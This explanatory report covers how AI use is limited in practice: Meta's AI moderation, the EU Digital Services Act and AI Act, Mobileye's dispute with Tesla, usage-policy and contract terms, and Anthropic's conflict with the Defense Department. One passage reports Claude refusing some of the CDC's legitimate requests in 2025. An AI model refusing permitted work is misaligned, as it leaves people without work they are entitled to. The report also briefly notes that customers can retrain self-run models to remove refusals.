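Meta raised the thresholds of its older classifiers while relying more on large language models. By May 2025 it was using these models to take posts out of the human review queue if the posts were very likely to follow the rules. This frees reviewers for harder cases, but when a model is wrong, a harmful post stays up and no reviewer sees it.

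In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside moderators over the next few years. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that have supplied them. People will still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

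Meta said it would deploy the new systems only once they "consistently perform better than our current methods", Social Media Today reported. Meta itself decides what counts as better and whether a system has met that condition. In early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer errors, according to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. Facebook also had less nudity in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to language models.

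These results support using the AI to moderate sexual content. They are weak evidence of how well it would handle hate speech in Palestinian Arabic, where a reviewer may need to recognize a joke, a quotation or a local political phrase. Language models learn from many languages and may well handle dialects better than Meta's older classifiers did, but Meta would have to test each dialect separately to establish that, even if the overall result were good.

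Independent checks may also become harder. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announces that it will use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and measure what remains, both may miss the same coded insult. Meta's figures would then show less abuse than users see. People who know the language could reduce this risk by labelling a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's decisions.

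TikTok has also replaced moderators with AI, but its best-known cuts affected its own employees. It cut several hundred jobs in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them in moderation. In 2025 it planned to close a Berlin trust and safety team of about 150 people, who went on strike, and it put several hundred more jobs at risk in the United Kingdom. TikTok said that automation already removed about 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules. Like Facebook's proactive rate, this figure measures how much work the software does without measuring its accuracy.

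### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by each official EU language (Articles 15 and 42). Under Article 20, a platform must also let users complain about moderation decisions, and qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, which cannot be left to software alone. The Act limits initial decisions less, since a platform can still remove posts automatically and set its own threshold for doing so.

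The figures by language would not have revealed the problem that BSR described, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is among the EU's 24 official languages, and a platform can comply fully without publishing an error rate for either. Meta's headline figures do not provide these rates, since they cover the United States or a whole platform. Meta may not have had a comparable figure for Hebrew even internally. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta struggles with content moderation specifically in Hebrew* quotes a report on internal documents that showed no measure of "policy precision" for the language. Meta replied that it had several other ways to check accuracy, including Hebrew-speaking auditors.

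A published error rate would also be too low if it counted only successful appeals, as YouTube's 2020 figures did. To learn how much abuse it had missed, a platform would need a separate sample of the posts it left up.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence, which concerned a closely related duty. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and Meta could contest it. That December the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. The case was about misleading account checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not automated moderation.

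The Act gives users in the EU some rights that others lack. In 2023, Meta told Human Rights Watch that people outside the EU could not appeal when the company reduced the reach of their posts. The Act did not require Meta to have a person supervise appeals from Gaza, because it protects users in the EU. The user who posted the Al-Shifa video got a human decision only after the Oversight Board chose the case.

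## Suppliers and contracts that limit how AI is used

A supplier, unlike the EU, can set limits wherever its customers operate, by writing them into contracts or refusing to sell. It often knows better than anyone which conditions its tests covered. But it wants to keep the customer, and it may be unable to see how the customer uses the product. Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the camera technology for the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, objected to how Tesla used the technology and eventually stopped supplying the company.

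### Mobileye's objection to hands-free driving

Mobileye made chips and software that interpret camera images to anticipate collisions. Fortune (2016) reported that nearly two dozen carmakers used its technology. Tesla installed the third-generation chip, EyeQ3, in the Model S and Model X. After the Williston crash in May 2016, Mobileye said that that generation of automatic braking handled rear-end collisions and would not respond to crossing vehicles, such as the truck in the crash. Autocar's *Autopilot supplier criticises Tesla for “pushing the envelope on safety”* quotes Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, calling Autopilot "a driver assistance system and not a driverless system".

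According to a Mobileye press release reprinted in Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016), the company told Elon Musk in May 2015 that it had safety concerns about hands-free use of Autopilot. Mobileye said Musk confirmed after a meeting that drivers would need their hands on the wheel to activate Autopilot, but that Tesla then released it in late 2015 with a hands-free mode. Mobileye argued that Tesla should not allow hands-free use "without proper and substantial technological restrictions and limitations". Tesla called Mobileye's account inaccurate, according to Krisher's *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use* (2016).

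In July 2016 Mobileye announced that its work with Tesla would end with EyeQ3. Tesla responded that Mobileye could not keep pace with Tesla's product changes. According to Fortune (2016), Shashua said in September that Mobileye had left because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", and that the association would hurt both his company and the industry. Tesla replied the next day that Mobileye had disparaged Autopilot's safety after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system. According to Reuters (2016), Tesla accused Mobileye of trying to make it stop that work, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars.

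Both companies had commercial reasons to present the split in their own favor. Mobileye made its claims in a securities filing as well as to reporters, which gives them some weight because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. But it kept supplying Tesla for months after the hands-free release, so its safety objection was not enough on its own to end the supply. By Mobileye's own account, the relationship became impossible when Tesla responded to the Williston crash by blaming the camera and then the radar. Electrek also noted that Mobileye did not answer one of Tesla's most serious allegations, that Mobileye had threatened to cut off chips for current cars unless Tesla agreed to use its products in later ones. Mobileye may well have been worried both about safety and about losing a customer to an in-house rival.

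### What changed after Mobileye left

Mobileye's departure removed its name from Autopilot but did not limit how drivers could use the system. Cars that Tesla had already sold kept their Mobileye EyeQ3 chips. That September, Musk said a revised Autopilot would still let drivers take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes while following a car at highway speed (Reuters, 2016). At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time.

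In October 2016 Tesla began building cars with its own vision system. Losing the supplier set Tesla back at first, because the new cars lacked features that the older ones had, including lane holding and automatic emergency braking. But Tesla restored those features over time, and drivers could still use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, as one did before the fatal Key Largo crash in 2019.

Mobileye had the most influence while Tesla still needed its chips. Mobileye's chip monitored the road, but Tesla's software controlled how long a driver could let go of the wheel, so Mobileye could not impose the limit itself. Mobileye had an assurance from Musk, but in its public statements it mentions no contract term requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Such a term might have allowed it to sue or withhold chips in 2015, before Tesla had a replacement.

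### Contract terms that limit use

A *permitted-use clause* states what the customer may do with a product. It can be very broad. The US Defense Department, for example, demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allow "all lawful uses". A clause can also rule out whole fields. Meta's licence for Llama 3, a family of models that anyone can download, bans use in the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". A clause works best if both sides can check whether the customer has complied. "A radiologist must sign the report before treatment" is easier to enforce than "for assistance only", because the hospital has a record of who signed and when.

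AI developers usually put these limits in a usage policy, a separate document that customers agree to follow, which lets the developer change the rules for many customers at once. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy bars certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". That comes close to a ban on use outside tested conditions, but the developer decides which applications are ready.

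*Audit rights* let the supplier inspect the customer's records. Suppose a hospital promises that a doctor will review every result but skips the review in 5% of cases. An auditor who checks 60 cases at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The audit is less useful if doctors sign results without reading them, because the records still look correct. Hospitals also have to protect patients' privacy, and a supplier may hesitate to investigate a customer it wants to keep.

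A contract can also allow the supplier to *suspend access* after a breach. Suspension is faster than a lawsuit, but it can harm people who depend on permitted uses. If a hospital uses one model to summarize records and also, against the rules, to choose drug doses, cutting off the account stops both. A clause that lets the supplier switch off only the dosing is easier to use because the permitted work can continue. California could similarly bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its city service.

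Other terms let the customer exceed the limits but make it pay more if something goes wrong. A *warranty* is a promise that the product will work as described, and an *indemnity* is a promise to cover the customer's losses if someone else sues. Either can lapse if the customer uses the product outside stated conditions. For example, OpenAI's indemnity for business customers covers copyright claims over its models' output, but not injuries to patients, and it does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. Michael Abràmoff, the founder of IDx-DR's maker, has argued that makers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for harm when doctors use it properly and within its label. A clinic would then have a financial reason to follow the label.

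The risk of losing an indemnity may be a weak reason to follow a contract. Suppose a hospital has a 1% chance each year of a $2 million claim that the indemnity would have covered. Losing the indemnity costs it $20,000 a year on average. If it can save $150,000 by dropping the second reader the contract requires, it still saves money overall. A small clinic that could not survive a $2 million claim would be more cautious.

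*Insurance exclusions* can have a similar effect. An insurer could encourage a hospital to use a medical program only for its cleared purpose by refusing to cover harm from other uses. But some recent exclusions are much broader. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that removes claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI. A hospital with such a policy isn't covered for these claims even if it follows the supplier's instructions, so the exclusion may discourage it from using AI but gives it no extra reason to use AI as tested.

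A customer can also be bound by its promises to other people. UnitedHealth, for example, was sued over plan documents that told members clinicians would make coverage decisions.

### AI developers' rules on medical decisions

The main developers allow medical uses but require human involvement. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also bar customers from automating high-stakes medical or insurance decisions without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats diagnosis, patient care and health insurance decisions as high-risk. A qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose that it used AI. These requirements apply when the output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so they may not cover a tool that only a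 hospital's own doctors see.

These rules protect one of the tested conditions, human supervision. Neither policy requires a hospital to test the model on its own patients, as hospitals should do with Epic's sepsis scores. A doctor could therefore use a model that nobody has tested for the task and still comply by reviewing every answer.

Developers can detect some breaches automatically. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that identify activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Software of this kind can recognize a request for a diagnosis or a drug dose. But the requests look the same whether or not a pharmacist checks the answers, because the check happens inside the hospital. The developer would probably learn of a missing review only from an audit, a complaint, a journalist or a lawsuit. Some health organizations also negotiate terms under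 which the developer does not keep their requests, which protects patients but leaves less to investigate.

Automatic limits also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission and expertise. This was a sensible exception for expert users, but a developer that makes many such exceptions has to keep track of which customers its tests and safeguards still cover.

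### Hosted models and software the customer runs

A supplier has much more control over a *hosted* model, which runs on computers that the supplier or its partner manages. The customer sends requests over a network, so the supplier can block requests or close the account. If the customer runs its own copy, the supplier may have no technical way to stop the customer from using it.

| | Hosted model | Copy the customer runs |
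|---|---|---|
| Seeing requests | Often possible, subject to privacy terms | Only if the customer shares them |
| Blocking a prohibited use | Filters on the service, plus refusals the model learned in training | Mainly refusals the model learned in training |
| Stopping use after a breach | Close the account | Demand that the customer stop, then sue |
| Changing the safeguards | The supplier can do it at any time | The customer has to install the change |

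If a customer breaks the terms of Meta's Llama licence, Meta can end the licence, and the customer must then delete the model and stop using it. But Meta cannot see the customer's computers, and the customer can retrain its copy to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The licence is most useful against a large company that Meta can identify and sue.

Anthropic also has little control over Claude Gov, the models it supplies for national security work, once the government deploys them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot then access, alter or shut down a model, or see the Defense Department's requests. The system records risk scores for requests, but Anthropic cannot read the scores either. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

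Customers have good reasons to want this independence. A hospital doesn't want a billing dispute with its supplier or a mistaken filter to disable a tool during an emergency. Controls that make it easier for a supplier to stop misuse also make it easier to interrupt proper use, so a hospital that uses a hosted model needs a backup and a contract that limits sudden suspensions.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

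A military dispute tested whether a supplier could keep its limits against a very powerful customer. The Defense Department had used Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in fall 2025 it demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions on lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude's training and testing did not make it safe for either use, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Department argued that it should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a supplier's restrictions could make military operations fail. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California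 ruled that one designation and the wider bans were unlawful retaliation, though the Department remained free to choose another supplier. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 20 Morse still predicted that it would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Anthropic refused to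 authorize these two uses of Claude, but it could not stop the Department from seeking them from another company, much as Tesla replaced Mobileye.

### The EU AI Act's rules on purpose and use

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these contractual limits into legal duties. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those used to triage emergency patients and to price health insurance.

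Under the Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. A provider that warns against a use in the manual but promotes it in advertisements therefore cannot rely on the manual alone. The provider of a high-risk system must also assess *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behavior may cause. It should first try to remove or reduce those risks through design, then warn users about what remains. For example, if the maker of a triage program can foresee that busy nurses will stop checking patients with low scores, a warning in the instructions may not be enough.

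Deployers of high-risk systems must take technical and organizational measures to follow the instructions. They must assign competent people to supervise the system. They must also monitor how it works and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions could still create a serious risk. A deployer that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). These duties go further than an FDA label, which doctors can lawfully depart from.

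Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organization legally becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first would have to manage the risks, prepare technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, as if it had developed the product. The original developer normally has to cooperate and share the necessary information, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban in a usage policy can therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them, which gives it a strong reason to follow the ban.

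The rule does not cover every way of exceeding tested conditions. A hospital that uses a system for the same purpose but gives each nurse twice as many alerts would probably remain a deployer, although it might break its duty to supervise the system properly. The Act's high-risk list omits content moderation, and driving systems in cars fall under EU vehicle-approval law rather than these duties.

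Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to give companies and regulators more time, and the main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as emergency triage |
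| August 2, 2028 (previously August 2, 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as some medical devices |

The hospital with the triage chatbot does not have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. EU medical device law may already apply, because software that helps decide on a patient's care can count as a device. Otherwise, the hospital's contract with the developer is the main limit on how it uses the chatbot.
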